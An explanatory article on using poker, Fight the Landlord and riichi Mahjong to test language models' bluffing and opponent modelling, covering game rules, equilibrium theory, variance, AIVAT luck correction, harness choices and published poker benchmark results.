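# Poker, Fight the Landlord and Mahjong as Tests of Bluffing and Opponent Modelling in Language Models

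## The three games and what each hides from the players

Texas Hold'em, Fight the Landlord (Dou Dizhu) and Mahjong are games of imperfect information. Players cannot see everything that matters, such as each other's hands, unlike in chess, where both players see the whole board. Computer scientists have written programs for card and tile games for decades, and more recently they have used these games to test large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots. To play well, a model has to estimate what the others hold, mislead them at times and adapt to their habits. In Fight the Landlord it may also have to help a partner it cannot talk to.

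Poker, which includes Hold'em, has the longest history in this research. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, note that the founding papers of game theory used poker to illustrate their ideas. Researchers took up Fight the Landlord and Mahjong later, though each has hundreds of millions of players.

### Texas Hold'em

Hold'em uses a standard 52-card deck. Each player receives two private cards. Five shared cards then appear face up: three at once (the flop), one more (the turn) and a last one (the river). A player's hand is the best five-card combination among the seven. Hands rank from a single high card through pairs, three of a kind, straights (five ranks in sequence) and flushes (five cards of one suit) up to the straight flush.

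Before the cards are dealt, two players post forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, so that there is a pot to play for. There are four rounds of betting, one before the flop and one after each of the three stages. A player facing a bet can call by matching it, raise, or fold, which gives up the hand and every chip already staked on it. With no bet to match, a player can bet or check, which adds no chips to the pot. In the no-limit form, a player can bet up to all their chips. If two or more players remain after the last round, they show their cards and the best hand takes the pot. If everyone else has folded, the remaining player takes the pot without showing their cards.

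Many tests use the two-player form of poker, called heads-up. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes matches on a public platform where language models play each other. In these matches, the blinds are 1 and 2 chips, and both players start every hand with 200.

Suppose at those stakes Ann posts 1 and Bob posts 2. Ann holds a ten and an eight and raises to 6. Bob, with a queen and a jack, calls, and the pot is 12. The flop is king, ten, three. Ann has a pair of tens. Bob has nothing yet, but an ace or a nine would give him a straight. Bob checks, Ann bets 6, Bob calls, and the pot is 24. The turn is a five and both check. The river is a two, so Bob has missed his straight. He bets 24 anyway, Ann folds, and Bob wins with the worse hand. Bob's last bet was a bluff, which is a bet or raise with a weak hand, made to get a player with a better hand to fold. To judge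 whether to call, Ann needed to know how often Bob bets with nothing in that situation, and because she folded she never finds out what he had.

Hold'em mainly tests betting, including bluffing. Players have few cards to act on, and the arithmetic of the shared cards is easy. The hard part is inferring a particular opponent's two hidden cards from the size of their bet.

### Fight the Landlord

Fight the Landlord has three players and uses 54 cards, the ordinary pack plus a red and a black joker. Suits do not matter. The red joker ranks highest, then the black joker, the 2, the ace, the king and so on down to the 3. Each player gets 17 cards, and the remaining three stay face down. The players then bid to be landlord, based on the strength of their hands. The winner picks up the three spare cards, which everyone gets to see under the usual rules, and plays alone with 20 cards against the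 other two players, the farmers. The first player to get rid of all their cards wins, and if that player is a farmer, both farmers win.

The landlord leads with any legal pattern: a single card, a pair, three of a kind with or without a spare card attached, a run of five or more consecutive ranks, a run of three or more consecutive pairs, and several others. The next player must beat it with a higher example of the same pattern or pass. After two passes in a row, the player who made the last play leads again with any pattern. A bomb, which is four of a kind, can be played on any pattern, and only a higher bomb or the rocket beats it. The rocket, which is the two jokers together, beats everything. Under the common scoring, each bomb or rocket also doubles the stake.

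*DouZero* (Zha, Xie and colleagues, 2021), which presents a strong program for Fight the Landlord, counts 27,472 possible plays over all hands and shows one hand with 391 of them available. Unlike poker bets of 200 and 201 dollars, similar plays are not interchangeable. Attaching the wrong spare card to three of a kind, for example, may break up a run and lose the game.

Fight the Landlord mainly tests how well partners cooperate without speaking. The farmers may not talk or show cards, so each has to work out what the other needs from their plays and passes. A farmer with a hopeless hand can still win by leading a low single card when the partner has one card left. The farmer also has to judge whether the landlord, who plays in between, can block that lead without weakening their own hand. The same lead is a blunder if the landlord is about to go out.

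### Riichi Mahjong

Of Mahjong's many regional forms, research on programs and language models has largely settled on the Japanese one, riichi Mahjong. Li, Koyamada and colleagues (2020) set out its rules in *Suphx*, their paper on a program that plays it. The set has 136 tiles, with four copies each of 34 kinds, which are the numbers 1 to 9 in three suits and seven honour tiles. Four players compete individually, each starting with 25,000 points. At the start of a round, each takes 13 tiles. Another 14 form the dead wall, which stays out of play apart from a few special draws, and the remaining 70 form the live wall.

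Players take turns drawing a tile from the live wall and discarding one face up. The first to complete a hand of four sets and a pair wins the round, if the hand contains at least one of about forty recognised scoring patterns. A set is three identical tiles, four identical tiles, or three consecutive numbers in one suit. A player can take another's discard to complete a set, but must then lay that set face up on the table.

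If the winning tile comes from the wall, all three opponents pay, but if it is an opponent's discard, that opponent pays the whole amount. Every discard therefore carries a risk, which rises sharply when someone declares riichi. A player who is one tile short of winning and has not taken any opponent's discards may declare riichi by staking 1,000 points, and cannot change the hand afterwards. The other three players then know that the hand is one tile short, but not which tile it needs.

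They do have evidence, because each player's discards lie in order in front of that player. Under the furiten rule, a player cannot win off a discard if any tile that would complete their hand is among their own discards. Any tile the declarer has discarded is therefore completely safe against the declarer. A good player can also estimate how risky it is to discard tiles close to those. A player with a promising hand has to weigh its chance of winning against the chance that the next discard lets someone else win, and often the right choice is to break up the hand and discard safe tiles until the round ends.

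So Mahjong mainly tests how well players read discards and defend. Players can also choose discards to mislead their opponents, but deception matters less than in poker. A game on Tenhou, a Japanese online platform, lasts 8 to 12 rounds, and players care about their final rank among the four. Li and colleagues point out that a leader in the last round may therefore deliberately let the third- or fourth-placed player win it. A test that scored each round separately would penalise this good play.

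### Counting what a player cannot see

A belief is a player's probability distribution over what the others hold, given everything seen so far. In poker, an opponent's range is the set of all hands the opponent could hold at a given point, each with its probability.

At the start of a heads-up poker hand, a player sees two cards, so the opponent can hold any of 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs from the 50 unseen cards. Once all five shared cards are on the table, 990 pairs remain possible. Both numbers are small enough for a program to keep a separate probability for each pair.

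Opponents' actions change those probabilities by an amount that depends on the opponent. Suppose a player holds an ace and a king. Three aces are unseen, so 3 of the opponent's 1,225 possible hands are pairs of aces, or 0.24%. The opponent then makes a big raise. If this opponent raises that way with every pair of aces and one in ten of all other hands, they would raise with 3 pairs of aces and about 122 other hands, so the probability of aces rises to 2.4%. If the opponent raises with every hand, the probability stays at 0.24%, and if the opponent raises only with aces, it is 100%. The cards and the raise are the same in all three cases, and the probability differs only because of what the player knows about the opponent. This makes it hard to test beliefs separately from opponent modelling, the practice of inferring how a particular opponent plays and changing one's own play to profit from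 it.

In Fight the Landlord, once the landlord's three extra cards are shown, each player does not know who holds 34 of the cards, which are divided 17 and 17 between the other two hands. There are about 2.3 billion possible splits, or fewer if suits are ignored, as they are in the game. Before the bidding, when the three extra cards are also unknown, there are about 18 trillion possible arrangements. A player who counts cards always knows which cards are still out, so the only uncertainty is who holds them.

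In Mahjong, a tile that has not appeared may be in any of three closed hands or still in the wall, part of which never comes into play. At the deal, a player sees 13 tiles and one indicator tile turned up in the dead wall, which leaves 122 unseen. There are about 10^49 ways to fill three hands of 13 from those, if the four copies of a tile are counted as different. Li and colleagues report an average of more than 10^48 hidden states over a player's decisions, which is consistent with this estimate.

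Published versions of these figures differ, and some are doubtful. Zha and colleagues cite estimates that an average decision in Fight the Landlord has up to 10^23 hidden states behind it, against 10^4 in no-limit Hold'em. Direct counting gives roughly 10^9 and 10^3, so Fight the Landlord still hides more, but by a much smaller margin. The same estimates put the number of distinct decision points at 10^126 in Hold'em and at most 10^83 in Fight the Landlord, which is a useful contrast. Hold'em has far more situations because bets come in so many sizes, but each has much less hidden behind it.

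The table adds two averages from *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?* (Wang, Bie and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models trained on eight card games. The Hold'em and Fight the Landlord games came from a program playing against a simple opponent, and the Mahjong games came from records of expert human play.

| | Heads-up no-limit Hold'em | Fight the Landlord | Riichi Mahjong |
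|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 2 | 3, one against two | 4, each alone |
| Private cards or tiles at the start | 2 | 17 (landlord 20) | 13 |
| Hidden from the player | the opponent's 2 cards, the shared cards to come | how 34 known cards divide between two hands | three hands of 13, the wall |
| Possible opposing holdings at the start | 1,225 | about 2.3 billion | about 10^49 |
| Average decisions per player per game | 1.9 | 12.4 | 164 |
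| Average legal actions per decision | 4.3 | 10.1 | 8.8 |

A "game" in the table is one hand in Hold'em but a whole match of many rounds in Mahjong. The Hold'em hands are short partly because the opponent played at random, and the average of 4.3 legal actions is that low only because the software offered just a few bet sizes. Still, the difference matters when planning a test, because a poker hand produces a result after a couple of decisions, while a Mahjong match produces a single final ranking after well over a hundred decisions per player.

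### Equilibrium, best response and exploitability

In game theory, a strategy specifies the probability of each action in every situation a player can meet. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Poker players call equilibrium play GTO, short for game-theory optimal.

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to pick each option with probability one third. Against such a player, every choice wins a third of the time, loses a third and ties a third, so nobody can do better than break even on average. If a player instead picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, the best response, meaning the strategy that earns most against this particular opponent, is always to play paper. Paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average profit of a quarter of the stake. A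 strategy's exploitability is the average amount a best-responding player wins against it, so this one has an exploitability of a quarter of the stake per round. Always picking rock has an exploitability of one full stake, and the equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

The example also explains why hidden information changes what a good move is. Nobody can say whether rock is a good choice without knowing how often the player chooses it. Facebook (2019), whose researchers built Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon University, draws the contrast with chess, where a good move is good however often one plays it. A poker player who never bluffs will find that opponents fold to every big bet, so even the strong hands earn little. Pluribus deals with this by first working out how it would act with every hand it could hold at that point, balancing the bluffs against the strong bets, and only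 then playing the hand it actually has. (How often a bluff is right is a calculation of its own.)

In a two-player game where one side's winnings are the other's losses, a zero-sum game, equilibrium play comes with a guarantee: it does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. The reason fits in a line. Write u(A, B) for the first player's average winnings when the players use strategies A and B, and let A₀ and B₀ be an equilibrium. Then

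u(A₀, B) ≥ u(A₀, B₀) ≥ u(A, B₀) for every A and B.

The right-hand inequality means that the first player cannot gain by leaving A₀, and the left-hand one means that the second player cannot gain by leaving B₀. Because the second player's winnings are minus u, no B can push u below u(A₀, B₀), so a player who sticks to A₀ wins at least that much on average. One seat may be better than the other, as in heads-up poker, but if the players swap seats, a player who follows the equilibrium in both makes up in the better seat for any losses in the worse one and averages zero or more.

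Equilibrium play guarantees only an average result of zero or more. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player breaks even on average, even against someone who plays rock every time. In poker, an opponent who makes real mistakes loses chips to an equilibrium player who makes no effort to find them. A language model can therefore have a good win rate at poker without modelling its opponents at all.

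Opponent modelling aims to win more than equilibrium play would. Against a player who always picks rock, switching to paper wins a full stake per round, while equilibrium play breaks even on average. But always playing paper also departs from the equilibrium, so the opponent can exploit it by switching to scissors. Brown and Sandholm add that, outside small games, existing methods for exploiting opponents needed too many observed hands to match human ability. Their own program plays a fixed strategy and does not adapt to its opponents.

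### Why the guarantee fails with three or four players

The proof above assumes that whatever hurts the first player helps the second, which is not true with three players. At an equilibrium among Ann, Bob and Carol, Bob cannot raise his own winnings by changing strategy, but he can still make a change that costs him 1 chip, costs Ann 5 and gives Carol 6. Ann can therefore lose even if she plays her equilibrium strategy perfectly. A weak player at a table of three or more can cause this by accident. A Mahjong leader who lets the fourth-placed player win the last round hurts the second-placed player in a similar way.

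In games with more than two players, equilibrium strategies chosen separately may also fail to form an equilibrium together. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from the others. Even spacing is an equilibrium, and since the whole arrangement can be rotated to any angle, there are infinitely many equilibria. If each player works out an equilibrium separately and takes a place in it, the places will probably come from different equilibria, so together they won't be an equilibrium. This cannot happen in two-player zero-sum games, where any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any for the other. Finding an equilibrium is also much harder with more players, and nobody knows an efficient general method.

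Fight the Landlord is a middle case because it has two sides but three players. Facebook extends the guarantee to zero-sum games between two teams, which is right if each team acts as one player with one agreed plan. But the farmers hold separate cards, cannot confer, and in a test may be two different models that have never played together. A model playing one farmer can follow its part of an excellent plan and still lose because its partner is following a different plan. The landlord has no firm protection either, because even if neither farmer can gain by changing strategy alone, the two might gain by changing together.

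In heads-up poker, testers can ask how far a model falls short of a fixed standard, play that cannot lose on average. Fight the Landlord and Mahjong have no such standard. Zha and colleagues call exploitability intractable to calculate in Fight the Landlord because the game is so large and has three players, so they rank programs by tournament results. Mahjong scores also depend on the particular opponents. For six-player poker, Brown and Sandholm likewise gave up on any theoretical target and aimed to beat strong humans consistently.

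### Specialised programs, and why language models play at all

Machines can already play poker at a superhuman level. In January 2017 the program Libratus beat four professionals at heads-up no-limit Hold'em over 120,000 hands (Fortune, 2019). In 2019 Pluribus beat professionals at the six-player game, winning about five big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands against five humans at a time.

Libratus and Pluribus both rest on a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. The program starts by playing at random against copies of itself. After each simulated hand, it reviews one player's decisions and computes how much better or worse each alternative action would have done. It adds the difference to a running total for that action, called its regret, and then picks actions with higher regret more often. Over many repetitions in a two-player zero-sum game, the average of its strategies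 approaches an equilibrium. There is no such proof for six players, but the method worked in practice. Pluribus trained for eight days on one 64-core server, using about $144 of computing, and refined its play during the game by searching a few moves ahead. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that Libratus had needed over 15 million core-hours. It also reports that the language models of spring 2026 still lost heavily to a modern equilibrium-based program when they played without special guidance.

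A strong poker program therefore doesn't need a language model. But games can show whether a system trained on general text, with no machinery built for cards, can reason about hidden facts and other minds well enough to act on the result. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues argue for using games to evaluate models. Models now score so high on fixed question sets that the sets no longer distinguish between them, and the questions may have leaked into the training data. Votes by humans or other models avoid the leak but introduce the judges' biases, such as a preference for long answers. A game produces new positions each time, ends in a result that needs no judge, and gets harder as the opponents improve, so scores do not bunch at the top.

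Each of these advantages has a limit. Fresh deals still allow some memorised play, because Hold'em has only 169 kinds of starting hand once one ignores which particular suits are involved, and strategy guides have long published how to play them before the flop. Scores stay spread out only if the opponents get stronger, and Wang and colleagues measured their Hold'em models against an opponent that acts at random, a test that will soon stop separating competent models. The result shows objectively who won the chips, but not why. Facebook remarks that top professionals commonly lose money over as many as 10,000 hands through bad luck alone.

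## Separating skill from luck when models play for chips

Pluribus beat professionals by about five big blinds per 100 hands after a correction for luck, but Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, put its raw result over the 10,000 hands at minus 7 big blinds per 100. A luck correction also changed the results for DeepStack, a program that played professionals heads-up in late 2016. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *AIVAT*, report that 11 professionals each finished 3,000 hands. Three of them won chips from DeepStack, one at more than 50 big blinds per 100 hands. After the correction, DeepStack was ahead of all 11.

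### How many hands a result needs

Poker players measure results in bb/100, the number of big blinds won per 100 hands. Strong professionals win about 5 bb/100, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models against a commercial poker program. That is a twentieth of a big blind per hand, while a player can win or lose 100 big blinds in a single hand.

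The standard deviation measures how widely results scatter around their average. In the first version of the AIVAT paper, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) had a program play a million hands against itself, with blinds of 1 and 2 chips and stacks of 200. The standard deviation of a single hand was 25.96 chips, or about 13 big blinds. If hands are independent, the standard deviation of their total grows with the square root of the number of hands. Over 100 hands it is therefore ten times as large, about 130 big blinds, which poker players write as 130 bb/100.

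If Ann beats Bob by an average of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, she can expect to be 500 big blinds up after 10,000 hands. The standard deviation of that total is 1,300 big blinds, so she will be behind about 35% of the time.

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured win rate and the true one:

standard error = s / √(n / 100)

Here s is the standard deviation in bb/100 and n is the number of hands. The range of 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate is the 95% confidence interval. After 10,000 heads-up hands the standard error is 13 bb/100, so the interval is about ±25. To detect a true edge of d bb/100, a test needs roughly

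n = 100 × (2.8 × s / d)²

The 2.8 is 1.96 plus 0.84. With 1.96 alone, the interval would exclude zero in only half the tests, because the measured edge falls below the true edge as often as it exceeds it. Adding 0.84 raises the chance of excluding zero to 80%. The formula divides by the square of the edge, so halving the edge quadruples the number of hands needed.

| True edge (bb/100) | Heads-up, s = 130 | Six players, s = 88 | Heads-up with AIVAT, s = 40 |
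|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,300 | 2,400 | 500 |
| 20 | 33,000 | 15,000 | 3,100 |
| 10 | 132,000 | 61,000 | 13,000 |
| 5 | 530,000 | 243,000 | 50,000 |

The six-player figure comes from the Pluribus hands, for which Kim and Sandholm report a raw standard error of 8.8 bb/100 after 10,000 hands. The last column reflects the luck correction described below.

### What the PokerBattle.ai ranking supports

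In October 2025 the developer Max Pavlov ran PokerBattle.ai, a five-day game of no-limit Hold'em among nine language models. Each model started with $100,000 in play money, and the blinds were $10 and $20. The game lasted 3,799 hands, according to tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament*. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that OpenAI's o3 won with a profit of $36,691. That is 1,835 big blinds, or 48 per 100 hands, nearly ten times a strong professional's win rate.

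The table gives intervals for the models whose final totals TechRadar reports, using both standard deviations from above. The six-player standard deviation is closer to that of a nine-seat game, but it comes from professionals and a program that folded most of their hands. Language models play far more loosely, so their results swing more.

| Model | Profit | bb/100 | 95% interval, s = 88 | 95% interval, s = 130 |
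|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +$36,691 | +48 | 20 to 76 | 7 to 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +$33,641 | +44 | 16 to 72 | 3 to 86 |
| Grok | +$28,796 | +38 | 10 to 66 | −3 to 79 |
| Kimi K2 | −$13,970 | −18 | −46 to 10 | −60 to 23 |
| Llama 4 | −$100,000 | −132 or worse | below −103 | below −90 |

Llama 4's last place is reliable. It lost its whole bankroll early, so its true loss rate was even higher than 132 bb/100. The order of the top three is not evidence of a difference in skill. o3 finished 4 bb/100 ahead of Claude, and the standard error of that gap is between 21 and 32 bb/100. In a nine-player game, this standard error is about 1.5 times that of one win rate, since the players take chips from each other. If the gap were real, confirming it would take 850,000 to 1.9 million hands per model.

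o3 probably was better than the average of this field, though even that is weaker than its interval suggests, because o3 is in the headline only for having finished first. If all nine models were equally good, the luckiest would still reach 48 bb/100 about one time in ten at the larger standard deviation. At the smaller one it would happen a few times in a thousand. The top three are also probably better than Kimi K2, with the same dependence on which standard deviation is right. DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Magistral all finished between zero and Grok's 38, too close together to put in order.

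The top three models won $99,128 between them, and Llama 4 lost $100,000. Van der Hoeven's *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table* recounts that Llama 4 played too many hands and that the other models responded by trying to get into pots with it. The ranking may therefore mostly reflect which models won the most from one very weak player, and that depends partly on seating. Victoria Livschitz, the poker player whose analysis van der Hoeven summarises, considers 3,800 hands too few for firm conclusions about playing strength.

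### Resetting stacks and dealing the cards twice

PokerBattle.ai topped up short stacks to 100 big blinds but let large ones grow. In one hand, Gemini put 500 big blinds ($10,000) into the pot with a pair of queens against o3's aces, an amount equal to more than a quarter of o3's final profit.

Resetting both stacks before every hand limits how many chips one hand can win or lose and makes every hand a sample of the same game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues reset to 100 big blinds, and Provost and colleagues to 200. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025), ten models instead play 100 hands with stacks carried over. A model that goes broke sits out the rest of the game, and the rating depends on chip counts and the order of elimination. This tests how well a model manages a growing or shrinking stack, a real skill in tournaments, but it makes the results noisier. The model that finished first in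 one seating went out early in another.

Duplicate dealing removes some of the luck that remains. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues shuffle the decks for 100 hands in advance and play the sequence twice, swapping the players' seats and cards the second time. If Ann has kings against Bob's aces in the first run, Bob has the kings in the second. If each player loses a whole stack with the kings, the two results cancel exactly.

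Duplicate deals stop cancelling luck once the players act differently. Suppose each player has put 10 big blinds into the pot. Ann needs one more heart for a flush, with one card to come and about a 20% chance of getting it. Bob bets 30. Ann calls, so she wins 40 if the heart comes and loses 40 if it doesn't, an average result of 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 40 = −24. When Bob has the same cards in the second playing, he folds and loses 10, which is 14 big blinds better on average than calling. But if Ann's heart comes, she finishes the two playings 50 big blinds ahead, because the duplicate deal doesn't correct for her lucky card.

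Playing each deal twice with the seats swapped cancels the luck of the cards only as far as both sides act alike. Billings and Kan describe this problem in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, and language models with memory make it worse. In Game Arena, each model sees the earlier hands of its 100-hand episode, so different histories lead to different reads and the two playings drift further apart. Softmax, which runs a poker ladder for AI agents, states that "deal luck cancels inside the pair", but this is true only to the extent that play matches.

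A tester can calculate how many hands duplicate dealing saves from ρ, the correlation between a model's results in the two playings of the same deal. Duplicate dealing needs 1 + ρ times as many hands as fresh deals for the same precision. With a correlation of −0.5 it needs half as many, and with a correlation of zero it saves none.

### Bootstrapping over episodes

The standard error formula assumes that hands are independent, but they aren't when a model adapts during an episode. If it misreads an opponent early on, it can lose chips in many later hands. With 100 hands per episode and an average correlation of only 0.01 between their results, the variance of the win rate is 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99 times what it would be if the hands were independent.

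Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues handle this with a block bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data in whole blocks. Each model has about 1,800 episodes. A computer draws 1,800 of them at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the win rate. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the win rates form the interval. Ideally it draws the two playings of each deck together, so that the interval accounts for the luck that duplicate dealing cancelled.

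Block bootstrap estimates how much luck remains in the results but does not reduce it. After 180,000 hands per model, the intervals still ran from about ±4 to ±12 bb/100, whereas the plain formula with a standard deviation of 130 bb/100 gives ±6 for every model. The widest interval belonged to Grok 4, the most frequent re-raiser before the flop, and implies an effective standard deviation of about 260 bb/100. The narrowest, for the cautious Gemini 3 Pro Preview, implies about 85. Some of Grok 4's spread may come from doing much better against some opponents than others. No single standard deviation fits all poker between language models, and the wider PokerBattle.ai intervals are safer to use.

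### Subtracting the luck with AIVAT

AIVAT, short for action-informed value assessment tool, estimates how much of a result was luck and removes it. In Ann's call above, her position was worth −24 before the last card. If the heart comes, she wins 40, which is 64 better than −24, so AIVAT subtracts 64. If it doesn't, she loses 40, which is 16 worse, so AIVAT adds 16. The adjusted result is −24 in both cases.

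In real poker nobody knows these values exactly, so evaluators use estimates, usually from a program that has played many hands against itself. Suppose the estimates are poor, and put Ann's position at +30 after a heart and −20 after any other card. The estimate before the card is then 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 20 = −10. The corrections become −40 and +10, and her adjusted results become 0 and −30. These still average −24 (0.2 × 0 − 0.8 × 30). The method computes the value before the card as the probability-weighted average of the values after it, so the corrections average zero however bad the estimates are. Bad estimates cost precision, and in this example the standard deviation falls from 32 to 12 instead of to zero. In general,

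adjusted result = base result + sum over events of (average estimated value before the event − estimated value after it)

AIVAT treats the deal of a card as luck. It does the same with a player's own random choices, provided the evaluator knows their exact probabilities. If a program bluffs 30% of the time in a given situation and happens to bluff this time, the difference between the bluff's estimated value and the average over its options, weighted by their probabilities, is luck. When a player's strategy is known, AIVAT also averages the base result over all the hands that player could have held, weighted by how likely each was to produce the same betting. It can do this because the opponent could not see those cards and would have acted the same way whichever hand the player held.

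In the self-play test, AIVAT cut the standard deviation from 25.96 to 8.10 chips. The number of hands needed varies with the square of the standard deviation, so about a tenth as many were enough. For the DeepStack match, where the value estimates came from a stronger program, Burch and colleagues report an 85% cut in standard deviation, which means 44 times fewer hands.

Nobody knows the exact probabilities with which a language model chooses its actions, but AIVAT still works well if the opponent is a program whose strategy the evaluator knows, as in the benchmark by Provost and colleagues. Over 5,000 hands, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 won raw chips from the benchmark's superhuman program at 29 and 21 bb/100. After adjusting for luck, their scores were −18 and −20 bb/100.

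When two language models play each other, the method can remove only the luck of the cards, which reduces it to an older method called MIVAT. In tests by Burch and colleagues, MIVAT cut the standard deviation by only 18%, so a match still needs about two-thirds as many hands for the same precision. It helped even less on the six-player Pluribus data, where Kim and Sandholm found that one set of value estimates lowered the standard error from 8.8 to 8.5 bb/100 and another raised it to 9.9.

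Kim and Sandholm show how to cheat with AIVAT. The proof that AIVAT is unbiased assumes that the value estimates are chosen before anyone sees the hands. They instead fitted the estimates to the Pluribus hands and made all 14 players appear to win more than 200 bb/100 at once, which is impossible because the players win chips only from each other. With other fits, they obtained overwhelming statistical evidence that each player was a winner and equally strong evidence that the same player was a loser.

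### Harness choices that change scores

A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that describes the game to the model, collects its move and handles illegal moves.

Provost and colleagues give the model a list of its legal actions and the smallest and largest raise allowed. Without the list, a model has to work out the limits from the betting, and it may be penalized for getting the minimum wrong even if its decision to raise was sensible. Game Arena's chess harness leaves out the list of legal moves so that finding them is part of the test. Both choices are defensible, but the results measure different abilities.

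In Game Arena's poker, a model that makes an illegal action gets one retry. If that fails too, the harness checks for the model, or folds if there is a bet to call. In the benchmark by Provost and colleagues, a baseline player that folded at every opportunity lost 65 bb/100 to the program. If an otherwise break-even model failed to give a legal answer at the start of one hand in 20, it would lose about 3 bb/100 from those folds alone, over half of a strong professional's edge. Forced folds later in a hand would lose more because the pot is larger.

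GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting took 636 hours to play 5,000 hands, or nearly eight minutes a hand. Game Arena allows 60 minutes per action, but a one-minute limit could make a strong but slow model fold often. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 scored −58 bb/100 instead of −18.

Game Arena's prompt tells models to maximise expected winnings, to play close to equilibrium by default and to deviate only to exploit an opponent. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues included these instructions because a model might otherwise protect its bankroll or play for entertainment. Provost and colleagues also tell models in their prompt that the opponent is a solver that approximates equilibrium, which gives a model little reason to look for weaknesses.

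With stacks of 200 big blinds instead of 100, a player can lose twice as much in one hand, and more of the money goes in on the later rounds, where the decisions are harder. The two stack sizes therefore test somewhat different skills, and their bb/100 figures are not directly comparable.

### A checklist for published poker rankings

*LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026) is a good test case. Six models each played 5,000 hands in 1,000-hand heads-up matches, and GPT-5.2 came first, winning an average of 143 big blinds per 100 hands.

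1. How wide is the interval? Ohanian gives none. At a standard deviation of 130 it would be ±36 for each model. GPT-5.2's lead of 54 over second-placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 would then just fail to reach significance, and the gap of 3 between second and third means nothing. Ohanian accepts that the ranking needs many more hands.
2. What does the ± sign mean? In the main results of Provost and colleagues it is one standard error for the GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 models but about two for Claude and Gemini, as their detailed results show. Claude Opus 4.6 at ±8.6 looks more than twice as uncertain as GPT-5.4 at ±3.7, but the standard errors are 4.4 and 3.7.
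3. Do stacks reset? Ohanian's models bought in again 368 times, and the average pot that Gemini won was about 180 big blinds. The real standard deviation was probably far above 130, and the intervals wider than in point 1.
4. Did both sides play the same cards? Ohanian describes no duplicate dealing. Where a ranking does use it, the interval should come from whole pairs or episodes.
5. Who lost the chips? DeepSeek lost 158,979 in Ohanian's matches, and the top three won 160,041 between them. As at PokerBattle.ai, a high win rate may mostly show who did best against the weakest player.
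6. Does the score count chips? DeepSeek won 64% of its hands, more than any other model, and finished last by a wide margin.
7. How often did the harness act for the model? Ohanian lists tracking invalid actions as future work, so some of DeepSeek's losses could be formatting errors.
8. If the score is luck-adjusted, whose strategy did the evaluators know, and did they fix the value estimates before play began?

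## How well language models play Texas Hold'em

In heads-up no-limit Hold'em, the best language models of spring 2026 lost between 13 and 18 big blinds per 100 hands to a program that plays close to equilibrium. The best model of February 2026 won 47 big blinds per 100 hands against other language models. Both figures come from careful tests, and they differ so much because a win rate depends on the opponents. A tester can give every model the same fixed opponent or hold a round robin, in which each model plays all the others, and the two methods do not always rank models in the same order.

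### Losses to a near-equilibrium program

In the benchmark by Provost and colleagues, every language model plays GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that learned by playing hundreds of millions of hands against itself. It works out its strategy during the hand instead of looking it up in a table. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the champion of the last computer poker competition, held in 2018, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. Each language model played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI with stacks of 200 big blinds. The models had no calculators, and the prompt described only the current hand, so they could not learn from earlier ones.

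The scores below are luck-adjusted with AIVAT.

| Player | bb/100 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 | 4.9 |
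| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| *Bot that always folds* | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −107.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 | 15.3 |
| *Bot that always checks or calls* | −241.0 | 13.4 |
| *Bot that acts at random* | −284.9 | 15.1 |
| *Bot that always goes all-in* | −380.6 | 2.2 |

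A player who folds every hand loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, an average of 75 bb/100. The folding bot lost a little less, presumably because GTO Wizard AI sometimes folds first. A model that lost more than 65 bb/100 would have done better by folding every hand, and GPT-4 lost twice that much. Grok 4's score is too close to the folding bot's to tell them apart.

The first five rows are also too close to rank. The gap between GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 is 6 bb/100, with a standard error of 6. GPT-5.3's lead of 15 over Gemini 3.1 Pro is almost four standard errors, so that difference is statistically significant. Raising GPT-5.3's reasoning from high to extra high increased the cost from $287 to $1,041 without measurably improving its score, which moved by 2 bb/100.

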